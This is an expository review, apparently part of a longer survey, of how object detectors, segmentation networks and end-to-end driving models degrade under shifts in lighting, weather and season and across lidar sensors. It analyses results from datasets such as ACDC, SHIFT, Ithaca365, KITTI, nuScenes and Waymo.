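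Training on day pictures translated into night ones probably prepares a detector better for the look of night than for the loss of signal in the dark. Xu notes that the outlines of vehicles remain clear in the translated pictures. On a real road at night, some of those vehicles would be almost invisible, and it is hard to tell which ones from a day picture.

### Night images or class balance

Replacing day images with night images also changes how often each class occurs in training. If traffic lights are more common in the night images, for example, the detector trains on more of them. The improvement could then come partly from a better balance of classes.

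Whether a class becomes more or less common at night depends heavily on the route. *CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) counts objects in SODA10M, a driving dataset from China. Pedestrians make up 12% of the objects by day and 8% at night in the training pictures, but 7% by day and 16% at night in the test pictures, which were mostly taken on other dates.

Two of Xu's results suggest that class balance explains only a small part of the gain from adding night images. The training set with 5,000 night images is only a quarter of the way from the all-day set to the evenly split one, so its class frequencies should have shifted by about the same fraction. Yet the detector trained on it achieved 74% of the total gain in score. Class frequencies could explain this only if the night images supplied the first useful examples of some class that hardly occurs by day.

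Translating day images changes the light but not the objects in each picture, and it raised the score by 6.1 points. Class balance cannot explain this gain unless Xu chose day images with an unusual mix of objects to translate.

A direct test would use another 40,000 day images, chosen so that each class appears as often as in the evenly split set. If the score at night stayed near 32%, class balance would hardly matter. Reporting average precision for each class would also help, since better balance should mainly benefit classes that became more common.

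### Detecting the shift without labels

Xu also tested whether a comparison of unlabelled images could reveal the shift before anyone measured the detector's accuracy. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar pictures are within each group and between the groups. Write u for the features of a day picture and v for those of a night picture. A function k gives the similarity of two pictures, with 1 for identical features and values near 0 for very different ones. Then

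MMD² = mean k(u,u′) + mean k(v,v′) − 2 mean k(u,v)

where each mean covers all pairs, including each picture paired with itself.

Suppose a single feature measures brightness. Two day pictures have the values 4 and 5, and two night pictures have 1 and 2. With k(a,b) = exp(−(a−b)²/2), the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.04 between them, so MMD² is 1.53. MMD² would fall to 0.43 if the night pictures had the values 3 and 4, and to 0 if they had the same values as the day pictures.

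A common way to judge such a value is to repeatedly divide the pictures into two groups at random and recalculate it. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a value at least as large as the original. In the example, two of the six possible divisions give 1.53, so the p-value is one third, and four pictures are too few to establish a difference.

Xu compressed each image into a short list of features and compared 1,000 training images with 1,000 night images, repeating this 30 times. The average p-value was 0.03 for the original day images and 0.15 when the training set also included translated images. Xu interprets the increase as evidence of a smaller shift between the training and night images.

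The p-value is a poor measure of the size of a difference because it also depends on the number of images. With 10,000 images, the test might detect a difference in both cases. The first p-value, 0.03, is also surprisingly high. Day and night are so easy to tell apart that 1,000 images of each should leave almost no doubt, so the compression or the choice of k probably discarded much of the difference.

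The test also cannot separate appearance shift from class-frequency shift, because both change P(x). Comparing only image crops of cars by day and by night would come much closer to measuring appearance shift.

### The same streets in different light

Day and night pictures often differ in location as well as light, so some researchers have recorded the same route more than once. For Dark Zurich, they drove the same laps of the city several times in one day, from daylight through twilight into night. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) extended the idea to fog, rain and snow. They recorded routes across Switzerland in one of these conditions or at night, then again on a clear day, and matched the pictures by GPS position.

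These datasets test segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The mean intersection over union is the average of these scores over 19 classes.

The researchers used the paired day pictures to help with labelling and adaptation. The daytime networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather pictures mostly from German cities. The main results do not compare one network on the same street by day and by night. The table gives scores for one type of network, DeepLabv3+, trained on different sets of pictures.

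| Training pictures | Test in fog | Test at night | Test in rain | Test in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear days | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on ACDC's night pictures instead of Cityscapes raises the night score by 34 points, but training on ACDC's daytime rain pictures raises it by 21. Much of that 21-point gain probably comes from the country, camera and labelling style that the rain and night pictures share, along with their dark skies and reflections. The 13-point difference between the two gains is a better estimate of what night pictures themselves contribute.

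The network trained at night also does better in fog, rain and snow than the other networks do at night. Inoshita and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with deer in colour and infrared pictures.

Scores differ greatly between classes even when a network has trained on night pictures. At night, cars score 85.0, about as high as in the other conditions. People score 67.4, which is lower than in rain or snow but higher than in fog, where distant people have little contrast. Traffic signs score 54.4, compared with at least 71.7 in the other conditions, and trucks score only 8.3. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low night scores of classes such as buildings, vegetation and signs to their being dark or poorly lit. The truck score is so low that the night pictures may contain too few trucks to measure it reliably.

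Some of the remaining loss occurs because the images lack the information needed to identify what they show. A second scoring system gives a network credit for marking a region as unrecognisable if the annotators could not identify it from the picture alone. Marking these regions perfectly would raise the night score from 59.2 to 67.1, but would add only 1.5 points in rain and snow.

Training on night pictures need not make a network worse on daytime ones. The network HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes alone, and 81.2 when trained on Cityscapes and all four ACDC conditions together. Unlabelled pictures were less useful than labelled ones. The best of eight methods for adapting a Cityscapes network to ACDC without labels scored 45.7 over all conditions, while 100 labelled ACDC pictures were enough to reach 47.1.

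Networks have improved a great deal since then. On Dark Zurich, the original method adapted a daytime network first to twilight and then to night, using daytime pictures of the same places to correct its labels. This raised the night score from 28.5 to 42.5. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 52.8, but on the 50 validation pictures instead of the 151 test pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

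Networks built on large pretrained models have gained even more. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, attributes significant progress to the move to such models. In *Causal-Tune*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC's validation pictures. It scored 56.2 at night, while older networks in the same comparison scored between 21 and 24. DeepLabv3+ achieved a similar score to the new network's in 2021 after training on labelled night pictures, though on a different test set.

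The new model still scores lowest at night, compared with 81.3 in fog and about 75 in rain and snow. Its pretraining probably included many night photographs, so the result mainly shows that a team can now do without labelled night pictures from the road.

### When the light keeps changing

A simulator can change the light while keeping everything else in a scene the same. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used one in *SHIFT* to produce 4,250 driving sequences with fixed conditions and 600 in which conditions change mid-sequence. The fixed sequences cover all combinations of weather, time of day and traffic density evenly, so the streets are not emptier at night.

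A detector trained on clear days scored 46.9 by day, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, and 15.4 at night. Class frequencies can explain little of this drop, because the simulated traffic is much the same at all hours. The size of the drop may not carry over to real roads, because the simulator's darkness is artificial, but a similar pattern appeared across conditions in BDD100K.

A drop in accuracy is more dangerous if the network remains confident. Sun and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A network that is 90% confident but right half the time has an error of 40 points. For segmentation in the simulator, the error rose from 3.3% by day to 64.7% at night, and on real BDD100K images from 9.6% to 48.6%. Averaging several networks reduced the night error, but only to about 40% on BDD100K, so low confidence is an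 unreliable sign of failure at night.

The sequences with changing light go from day to night and back to day. Sun and colleagues used TENT, a test-time adaptation method that needs no labels, to adjust a segmentation network on every frame so that its predictions became more certain. This improved accuracy at night, but the network did not regain its original daytime accuracy when daylight returned. The adjustment speed that worked best at night also reduced daytime accuracy the most.

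The car could keep a copy of the daytime network as a precaution and switch back to it in the morning, which may help because day and night alternate regularly. This would be harder with weather, which does not change on a regular schedule, or in a tunnel, where the light changes within seconds.

CLAD tests a similar cycle on real, labelled pictures. Verwimp and colleagues ordered pictures from SODA10M by time to form a stream of three days and three nights in November 2019. They cut out 22,249 objects of six classes, including cars, pedestrians and tricycles. A network trains on each object once, in order. At every switch between day and night, the researchers measure its balanced accuracy on a fixed test set that contains both.

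Plain fine-tuning on each new batch averaged 36.8% over these tests. Accuracy on each class closely followed how common that class had recently been in the stream, and daytime and nighttime accuracy rose and fell as the stream alternated between day and night. The paper plots these swings at every switch but doesn't list the values. A replay buffer of 1,000 old examples, divided equally among the classes, raised the average to 53.5%, although accuracy still followed the stream. The best entry in a competition also used a replay buffer and reached 68.6%.

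It is hard to tell how much of the forgetting comes from darkness. *AR-TTA* (2023), which reuses the benchmark, notes that ordering the data by time shifts both the mix of labels and the conditions. Tricycles are the clearest example, with 221 in the training days and none in the training nights. A network can forget tricycles because the night data contains none, even if their appearance doesn't change. Tricycles count for a sixth of balanced accuracy, so forgetting them has a large effect on the score. The replay buffer restores both the missing classes and the earlier lighting, so its success does not separate the two causes. A buffer with equal numbers of day and night examples for each class would be a useful comparison.

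Verwimp and colleagues also made a detection version, in which a detector trains first on images of city streets by day in clear weather, then on highways by day, then on night scenes and finally on rain. *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022) notes that cars look different at night and that highways also show them from other angles. After the last stage, plain fine-tuning reached an average precision of 59.8% over the four conditions, and forgetting was milder than in most classification tests.

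The winning team reached 74.7%. It stored 250 old images and trained each new version to imitate the previous one, but its largest gain came from replacing an older type of network with a pretrained transformer, which added more than 15 points and reduced forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. The transformer also did better on ordinary detection tests, though by a smaller margin.

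## Driving models tested under separate changes of season, weather and light

When snow and darkness change a road at the same time, it is hard to tell which caused a driving network to fail. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks in a simulator under one change at a time, then under two or three together. These networks turn camera images directly into driving commands without labelling objects, so their scores measure how well a car drives and only indirectly what the network recognises.

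### A simulator made of recorded drives

The simulator, VISTA, replays camera recordings of real drives instead of drawing an artificial world. It calculates where the simulated car has moved, finds the recorded frame taken closest to that position, projects it into three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). The network responds to this picture, the car moves again, and the cycle repeats. In this closed loop, a small steering error changes the next picture, so errors can build up as they would on a road, an effect that a test on a fixed set of pictures would miss.

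VISTA uses real recordings, so its snow and darkness are realistic, but it cannot add snow to a road filmed in July. To change the season, the researchers have to switch to another recording, which may also show a different stretch of road. Sun and colleagues' simulator avoids this problem, but it generates darkness artificially instead of using real recordings.

The recordings are also short. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) and *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator with about two hours of driving. This covered eight combinations of scene, season, weather and light, or about fifteen minutes per combination on average.

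Mallak and Maalouf describe a condition by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other actors on the road are cars or animals. They trained most of their networks on rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the other actors. A test episode lasts up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and ends early if the car hits something or leaves its lane. They ran 100 episodes per condition and scored how far the car got without failing.

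### One change at a time

The table gives the average drop in closed-loop performance, relative to the condition in which a network trained.

| Change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
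| Autumn to summer, and day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the rows come from different networks. The 85% drop from autumn to spring comes from the only network trained in autumn, which was trained on a single recorded drive. That drop probably reflects the tiny training set more than any difference between the seasons, since networks trained in summer lost only 15% in spring. The drop from night to day is harder to explain, because the paper describes no network trained only at night. Inoshita and colleagues found the opposite pattern in deer.

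The figure for rain probably comes from one network as well. All the rain recordings in the published results are from the city, so only a network trained in the city on dry days can isolate the effect of rain. Only one network meets this condition. It is among the strongest in the study, and its 93.1% success rate in urban rain matches the reported drop. A network with the same pretrained features lost 7.9% from day to night. The 31% drop for darkness is an average that includes much weaker networks, so it is doubtful that night is four times as harmful as rain.

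Mallak and colleagues provide a better comparison of the seasons, because all their networks trained on the same rural summer days. The table gives success rates for four of their five networks in tests where the other cars were of types not in the training data. The first network trained only on the driving data. The others use large pretrained networks, which stay fixed, to supply features to a small driving network that is trained for the task.

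| Test condition | No pretraining | Image-only features | BLIP-2 features | BLIP-2 features, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, spring | 84% | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Rural, autumn | 90% | 95% | 91% | 96% |
| Rural, winter with snow | 14% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Rural, summer night | 30% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| Urban, summer day | 55% | 77% | 62% | 82% |
| Urban, summer rain | 69% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
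| Urban, summer night | 45% | 81% | 78% | 87% |

BLIP-2 is a model pretrained on pictures and text. For the results in the last column, the researchers hid a random half of each frame's patches so that the driving network could not depend on any particular patch. This works because the patches' features overlap heavily. Of 64 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, 17 account for 90% of the variation.

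Spring and autumn did little harm to any of these networks. Snow almost disabled the network without pretraining, but those with pretrained features still succeeded 88 to 99% of the time. The snowy pictures therefore contained enough information to follow the road, and the network without pretraining failed because the road looked unfamiliar. Winter always came with snow in these tests, so they cannot separate the effect of snow from that of bare trees or a low sun.

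### Which networks cope best

Mallak and Maalouf also compared how different types of network performed according to how many factors had changed. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them, while a convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

| Network | No change | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
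| Vision transformer | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames at once | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Vision transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Pretrained features made the largest difference. Over all changed conditions, the plain transformer averaged 57%, compared with 84% with features from DINO, 86% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. Using 16 frames instead of one did not help. The researchers call the multi-frame networks more resilient to the first change, but the 16-frame network succeeded only 61% of the time under its training conditions, so its success rate had less room to fall.

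The number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty because the averages cover different conditions. This is why the BLIP-2 network did slightly better with three changes than with two. Its worst result, 60.6% in the city on a dry day, involved only one change. The average for three changes covers only three conditions, including snowy rural roads with animals, where the network scored 98.7%.

BLIP-2 is also very slow, taking about 2.4 seconds per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, though the simulated car presumably waits for the output. The plain transformer takes 17 milliseconds and the DINO version about 40, so DINO is more practical than BLIP-2 for a real car.

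More varied training data helped in the weakest conditions. Training the BLIP-2 network on summer nights as well raised its success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, and adding city drives too raised its success in urban rain from 80.7% to 93.1%. Increasing the training data from 5 to 14 summer drives produced a gain of 4.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 11.8 points compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer ones, so it also reflects the change of season.

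### Testing whether two changes compound

Suppose one change lowers a network's success by a fraction a and another lowers it by b. If the two changes cause failures independently, the network should succeed at a rate of (1−a)(1−b) when both occur. The expected drop is

d = 1 − (1−a)(1−b) = a + b − ab

If the measured drop is larger, the changes compound. If it is smaller, they partly offset each other.

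In Mallak and Maalouf's averages, the score falls by 31.15% from country to city and by 31.00% from day to night. Multiplying the fractions that remain gives an expected combined drop of 1 − 0.6885 × 0.6900, or 52.5%. The measured drop is 28.6%, less than for either change alone. Multiplying is exact if the score is the share of episodes without a failure. If it is the average share of the route completed, and failures happen at constant rates that add up, the expected drop is about 50%, still well above the measured one.

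Averages can mix different networks, so the test is worth repeating on a single one. The BLIP-2 network trained on rural summer days succeeded 60.6% of the time in the city by day and 92.1% in the country at night. If the two changes had independent effects, multiplying these rates would give the success rate in the city at night, 55.8%. The network actually succeeded 84.8% of the time there, 24 points more than in the city by day.

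Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see. Alternatively, the daytime city recording may be unusually difficult. In the study by Mallak and colleagues, four of the five networks also did better in the city in rain than on a dry day, which street lamps are unlikely to explain.

All the published night recordings are from summer, so a network trained in spring cannot be tested at night without also changing the season. Its loss from darkness alone is therefore unknown, and the 81% drop for spring to summer combined with day to night may not show the strong compounding that the researchers infer from it. If darkness alone reduced the network's success by 31%, the change of season would have to reduce it by 72% by itself to explain the combined drop without compounding. That is unlikely, because the spring network averaged 77% success over its single changes. If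 darkness reduced its success by 70%, as it did for the network without pretraining, a seasonal loss of 37% would be enough. Settling the question would require testing the network on night recordings from spring.

Outside driving, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100,000 models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* and found that simultaneous shifts usually do more harm than a single shift. This does not show that the shifts compound, because two independent changes would also do more harm than one.

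### What a driving score leaves out

The reported drops combine lane keeping with obstacle avoidance, so a network could follow the road edge well but detect deer poorly, or detect deer but steer badly. The small drop from cars to animals therefore does not show that the network recognises animals. To test that, the researchers would need to measure the network's internal features for animals in each condition, or at least count collisions separately.

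The simulator, VISTA, may also contribute to the losses at night. When the car strays far from the middle of the lane, VISTA has no recorded picture for part of the view and leaves it black. Wang and colleagues found that their network had learned to exploit this flaw by using the black areas as a cue. Most of the picture is dark in a night recording, so a network that relies on this cue might steer wrongly for a reason that does not exist on a real road.

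Wang and colleagues also tested their networks in a real car on a rural test track. The safety driver had to intervene 7.3 times per kilometre with the network without pretraining, and never with the one using BLIP-2 features. In ten encounters with a pedestrian, the driver intervened eight times with the first network and never with the second. The tests took place two years after the training recordings but in the same season, summer, so they support the ranking of the networks but not the size of the seasonal drops.

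### Driving the same road in every season

On real roads, researchers can drive the same route in different seasons. Most such datasets test whether a car can work out where it is, rather than what is around it. For Oxford RobotCar, the best-known older example, a car drove one route about twice a week for around a year, covering more than 1,000 km, according to the survey *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Related Datasets* (2021). The dataset had no object labels, so *DisPlacing Objects* (2023) added them to test vehicle detection at night.

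*4Seasons* (Wenzel, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 350 km of driving in nine environments, recorded for work on finding a car's position. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) repeats a route in Toronto over a year and labels cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but only in the drives recorded in sunny weather. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) extends *Boreas* with 60 drives on nine routes and, like *4Seasons*, tests how well a car tracks its position.

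Nordland is the most informative of the place-recognition datasets. It shows a 729 km railway journey in Norway, filmed once in each season. If each place counts as a class, every class appears exactly once per season and is filmed from the same track, so class frequencies and viewpoint stay the same. The change between seasons is therefore almost purely an appearance shift.

*DisPlace* (Rajani, Milford and Fischer, 2026) tested methods that take a picture from one season and search for the same place among 27,592 pictures from another. When searching summer pictures, NetVLAD, an older method, found the right place for 47.5% of autumn pictures but only 7.6% of winter ones. MegaLoc, a recent method, found it for 79.6% and 70.0%, so better features removed most of the extra loss in winter. Percentages from different studies are not comparable. For the method MixVPR and the same pair of seasons,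 *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modelling via Matrix Factorisation for Visual Place Recognition* (2025) reports 78.4% and *DisPlace* reports 53.1%, possibly because the two studies differ in how exact a match has to be.

Rajani and colleagues also propose a way to use pictures from several seasons. They calculate one matrix, S_W, for how the features of a place vary between seasons, and another, S_B, for how average features vary between places. They then look for directions ω in feature space that maximise

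(ωᵀ S_B ω) / (ωᵀ S_W ω)

and discard the rest. This keeps directions that distinguish places and removes those along which the seasons move them. With the other three seasons as references, NetVLAD's score on winter pictures rose from 11.2% with the best single season to 27.2%. MegaLoc's rose only from 87.9% to 90.0%, probably because its features already depended less on the season. The same calculation could in principle help with animals or vehicles, if labelled pictures of each class existed in every season.

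Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022) created *Ithaca365*, the most useful dataset for recognising objects, by driving a 15 km route 40 times over a year and a half, in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. They labelled 7,000 images with six classes, including cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and trained one network per condition. They also trained networks to mark the road surface. The table gives mean average precision for objects and, for road more than 30 metres away, the overlap between the marked and true areas.

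| Task and training images | Sunny | Rainy | Snowy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, trained in sun | 54.3 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 29.4 |
| Objects, trained in the test condition | 54.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 30.2 |
| Distant road, trained in sun | 57.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Distant road, trained in the test condition | 57.3 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 55.1 |

The object network trained on sunny data scored 13 points lower in snow. Training on snow data recovered about 6 of those points, even though the training set was smaller. At night, the sun-trained network scored 25 points lower, and training on night data recovered only 1 point. Yu and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from training a detector on non-daytime images. The mix of object classes on the road also differs from drive to drive, which may explain part of each drop.

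The road test is better controlled because it has a single class and each condition has the same number of images from every location. Training on images from the test condition recovered about three quarters of the lost performance in both snow and darkness. The researchers had mapped the road in good weather and projected it into the other images, so the labels include road that is hidden in the dark or under snow. A network can learn to infer where a hidden road runs from its visible surroundings, but it cannot locate a hidden pedestrian this way.

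Ithaca365 sorts its drives by weather and light, so a sunny drive could be from January or July. Its snow results are the closest to a seasonal test of object recognition on real roads, but they do not show whether a detector trained on images with summer foliage would miss more pedestrians on a clear, snowless winter day.

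## Vehicles whose sensors are replaced or differ

A driving network trained to recognise cars and pedestrians may have to do so with different sensors when it is used in another type of vehicle or its operator installs new hardware. Researchers have studied this most closely for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

### How lidar describes a car

A typical roof lidar sends out 32 or 64 beams, each at a fixed vertical angle, and spins ten or twenty times a second. When a pulse reflects back from a surface, the sensor calculates the distance from the travel time and records a point in three-dimensional space. A car therefore appears as a few rows of points, one row for each beam that hits it.

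Suppose the sensor faces the rear of a car of height h and width w at distance d. If neighbouring beams are an angle α apart and successive pulses of one beam are an angle β apart, both in radians, the number of points on the car is roughly

n = h/(dα) × w/(dβ)

where h/(dα) is the number of rows and w/(dβ) the number of points in each row. Halving the number of beams over the same field of view roughly doubles α, which halves the rows. Spreading the same beams over a wider field of view also thins out the rows, because more beams pass over the car or hit the road in front of it.

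The table applies the formula to a car 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide, 30 metres away. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo are the three driving datasets that lidar researchers use most. The beam data come from *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The calculation assumes that the beams are evenly spaced, but real beams often aren't.

| Lidar | Beams | Vertical field of view | Rows on the car | Points on the car |
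|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | 20.0° | 9.0 | 195 |
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 6.7 | 120 |
| KITTI with half the beams | 32 | 26.8° | 3.3 | 59 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40.0° | 2.2 | 23 |

The same car has about 8.5 times as many lidar points in Waymo as in nuScenes. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar difference in the real data, with about ten times as many points per car in Waymo. Doubling the distance halves both the number of rows of points on the car and the number of points in each row. At 60 metres, the car has about six points in nuScenes, nearly all in one row.

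A lidar's mounting height changes which beams hit the car and where the others meet the road. On flat ground, a beam angled 5° downwards reaches the road after 23 metres if the lidar is 2 metres up, and after 34 metres if it is 3 metres up. Beams from a roof-mounted lidar also hit the bonnets and roofs of nearby cars, while beams from one at bumper height hit only their sides.

### Moving a detector between KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo

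Lidar detectors draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. In most of the following tests, a detected car counts as correct only if the volume shared by the predicted and annotated boxes is at least 70% of the volume they cover together. This threshold is strict, since a box in exactly the right place but 13% too large in length, width and height reaches only 69% and counts as a miss.

Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that detectors transferred very badly under this rule. A detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, had an average precision of 12.3% on Waymo's recordings of American streets, compared with 67.9% for one trained on Waymo. A detector trained on Waymo scored 13.2% on KITTI, compared with 68.9% for one trained on KITTI.

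The main reason was the size of the cars, not the sensor. With a looser overlap requirement, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there, so they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes badly. American cars are larger than German ones, and a detector trained on Waymo drew American-sized boxes around German cars. Giving each detected car its true size, without moving or turning the box, raised the score from 13.2% to 60.6%.

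That test needs the true answers, so the researchers also tried a practical correction. They shrank the cars in the Waymo training data, both points and boxes, by the difference in average size between the two datasets, then trained the detector further. This raised the score on KITTI to 47.1%. Further training on ten labelled KITTI scenes instead raised it to 51.8%.

Newer methods recover much more. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) compares its method with older ones for detecting cars. The table gives the average precision of the PV-RCNN detector.

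| Training → test data | Unchanged | Size correction (2020) | Self-training (2021) | Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → KITTI | 37.2% | 49.5% | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| Waymo → KITTI | 22.0% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 21.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 38.6% |

In self-training, the detector labels scans from the new dataset and then trains on those labels. Zhao and colleagues add camera pictures during training. Cars of the same type look much more alike across datasets in photographs than in point clouds, so they train the detector to compute features from a car's points that match the features from its photograph. They also use the pictures to label distant cars that the lidar detector misses. From nuScenes to KITTI, their method closes 90% of the gap between the unchanged detector and one trained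 on KITTI, but from Waymo to nuScenes it closes only 32% of the corresponding gap. From Waymo to KITTI, a 2024 method did slightly better than theirs, with 74.5%.

The size correction nearly triples the score from Waymo to KITTI but adds less than a point from Waymo to nuScenes. Part of nuScenes was recorded in Boston, where cars are presumably about as large as in Waymo's cities, but the nuScenes lidar is much sparser. To account for this, Wei and colleagues thinned Waymo's scans before training. The 32 beams in nuScenes cover a field of view twice as wide, so they correspond to only 16 of Waymo's beams. Training on scans with 16 beams and fewer points per beam, together with a second step described below, raised the score on nuScenes from 21.5% to 25.6%, more than self-training did. The larger obstacle is therefore probably car size between Waymo and KITTI, and lidar between Waymo and nuScenes.

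Even differences in simple data conventions can lower a detector's score by many points. *MUSDA* (2026) tests a detector trained on nuScenes on Waymo data, with a looser overlap rule. Shifting the coordinates to make the datasets more comparable raised the score for cars from 25.8% to 34.2%. Removing the intensity values, which record how strongly each surface reflected the laser, raised it further to 44.0%. Lidars report intensity on different scales, so a detector can easily misread another sensor's values. But the score for pedestrians fell from 17.3% to 12.2% over the same two steps, mostly after the intensities were removed, so these values probably helped to distinguish people from posts and bushes.

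Labelling rules also differ. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *LiDAR-CS Dataset* that KITTI's annotators labelled only objects in the front camera's view, while the other two datasets have labels all around the recording vehicle. Unless the test excludes the unlabelled area, a car correctly detected behind the recording vehicle counts as a false alarm. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, KITTI's class "car" corresponds to Waymo's broader class "vehicle".

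The most recent results are for segmenting lidar points instead of pixels. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (October 2026), Rist, Triess and colleagues used no data from the new sensor. They combined successive scans of a street into a dense model and trained the network to predict this model from a single sparse scan, so it would learn the shape of the street instead of the pattern of the beams. The table gives the mean intersection over union.

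| Training → test data | Unchanged | With the dense model | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | 74.7 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | 69.7 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | 69.7 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | 61.1 |

The method helped with transfers between Waymo and nuScenes but slightly lowered scores for transfers to and from KITTI. Rist and colleagues doubt that the beam pattern explains this, because all three datasets have different beam patterns. They suspect the surroundings, since nuScenes and Waymo come mostly from dense cities, while KITTI also includes highways and less populated areas.

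### Changing only the sensor

Fang and colleagues simulated several lidars in identical scenes to isolate the effect of the sensor. They used real scans as the background and placed computer models of cars, trucks, pedestrians and two-wheelers in them. Every lidar was at the same height, and the labels were the same for all. The table gives the mean average precision of the detector CenterPoint over five classes.

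| Test sensor | Trained on the 64-beam sensor | Trained on the test sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 40 beams | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| 32 beams | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| 16 beams | 27.7% | 47.6% |

Moving the detector from a 64-beam lidar to a 32-beam one lowers its score by 36 points. Retraining on the 32-beam sensor recovers 15 of them. The other 21 are lost mostly because many objects have too few lidar points for this detector to recognise them. With 16 beams, the score drops by 50 points, and retraining recovers 20.

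The number of beams alone is a poor guide to performance, since the 40-beam sensor does almost as well as the 64-beam one and far better than the 32-beam one. Its beams are probably packed more closely near the horizontal, where distant objects are. More points do not necessarily help, since a detector trained on 32-beam data scored 56.9% on its own sensor but 51.2% on the 64-beam sensor.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on real data by deleting beams from KITTI scans. A detector trained on all 64 beams scored 65.9% with 32 beams and 47.5% with 16. To reduce the loss, they trained a second copy of the detector on thinned scans to reproduce the features that the first copy, the teacher, computes around possible objects in the full scans of the same scenes. This brings the features of a sparsely scanned car closer to those of a densely scanned one. The scores rose to 70.2% with 32 beams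 and 59.9% with 16.

Self-training works well between KITTI and the other datasets, but here it lowered the score, from 47.5% to 42.4% with 16 beams. This may be because a detector that misses many cars in sparse scans also leaves them out of the labels it creates for its own training.

*Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (Richter, Faion and colleagues, 2022) compares two types of real lidar instead of simulating a sensor by deleting beams. One car carried both types, a high-resolution 64-beam model and a low-resolution 32-beam model. The sensors recorded at the same time over 7,800 km in six European countries, so weather, traffic, streets and car sizes were identical. The researchers then calculated how many points an object needed, on average, for the detector to find it half the time.

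| Training sensor | Tested on high resolution | Tested on low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| High resolution | 62 points | 98 points |
| Low resolution | 72 points | 70 points |

The detector trained on high-resolution data needs 98 points from the other sensor, while the detector trained on that other sensor needs 70. If only the number of points mattered, this requirement would be the same for all four pairings of training and test sensor, so the arrangement of the points matters too. Average precision was 6 to 7% higher, in relative terms, when the training and test sensors matched.

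With the real lidars, unlike in the simulation, the detector trained on low-resolution data did 11% better on the high-resolution sensor than on the low-resolution one. This may be because the two real lidars have more similar beam patterns than the simulated ones. Upgrading a lidar could therefore raise or lower accuracy before any retraining, depending on the lidar models.

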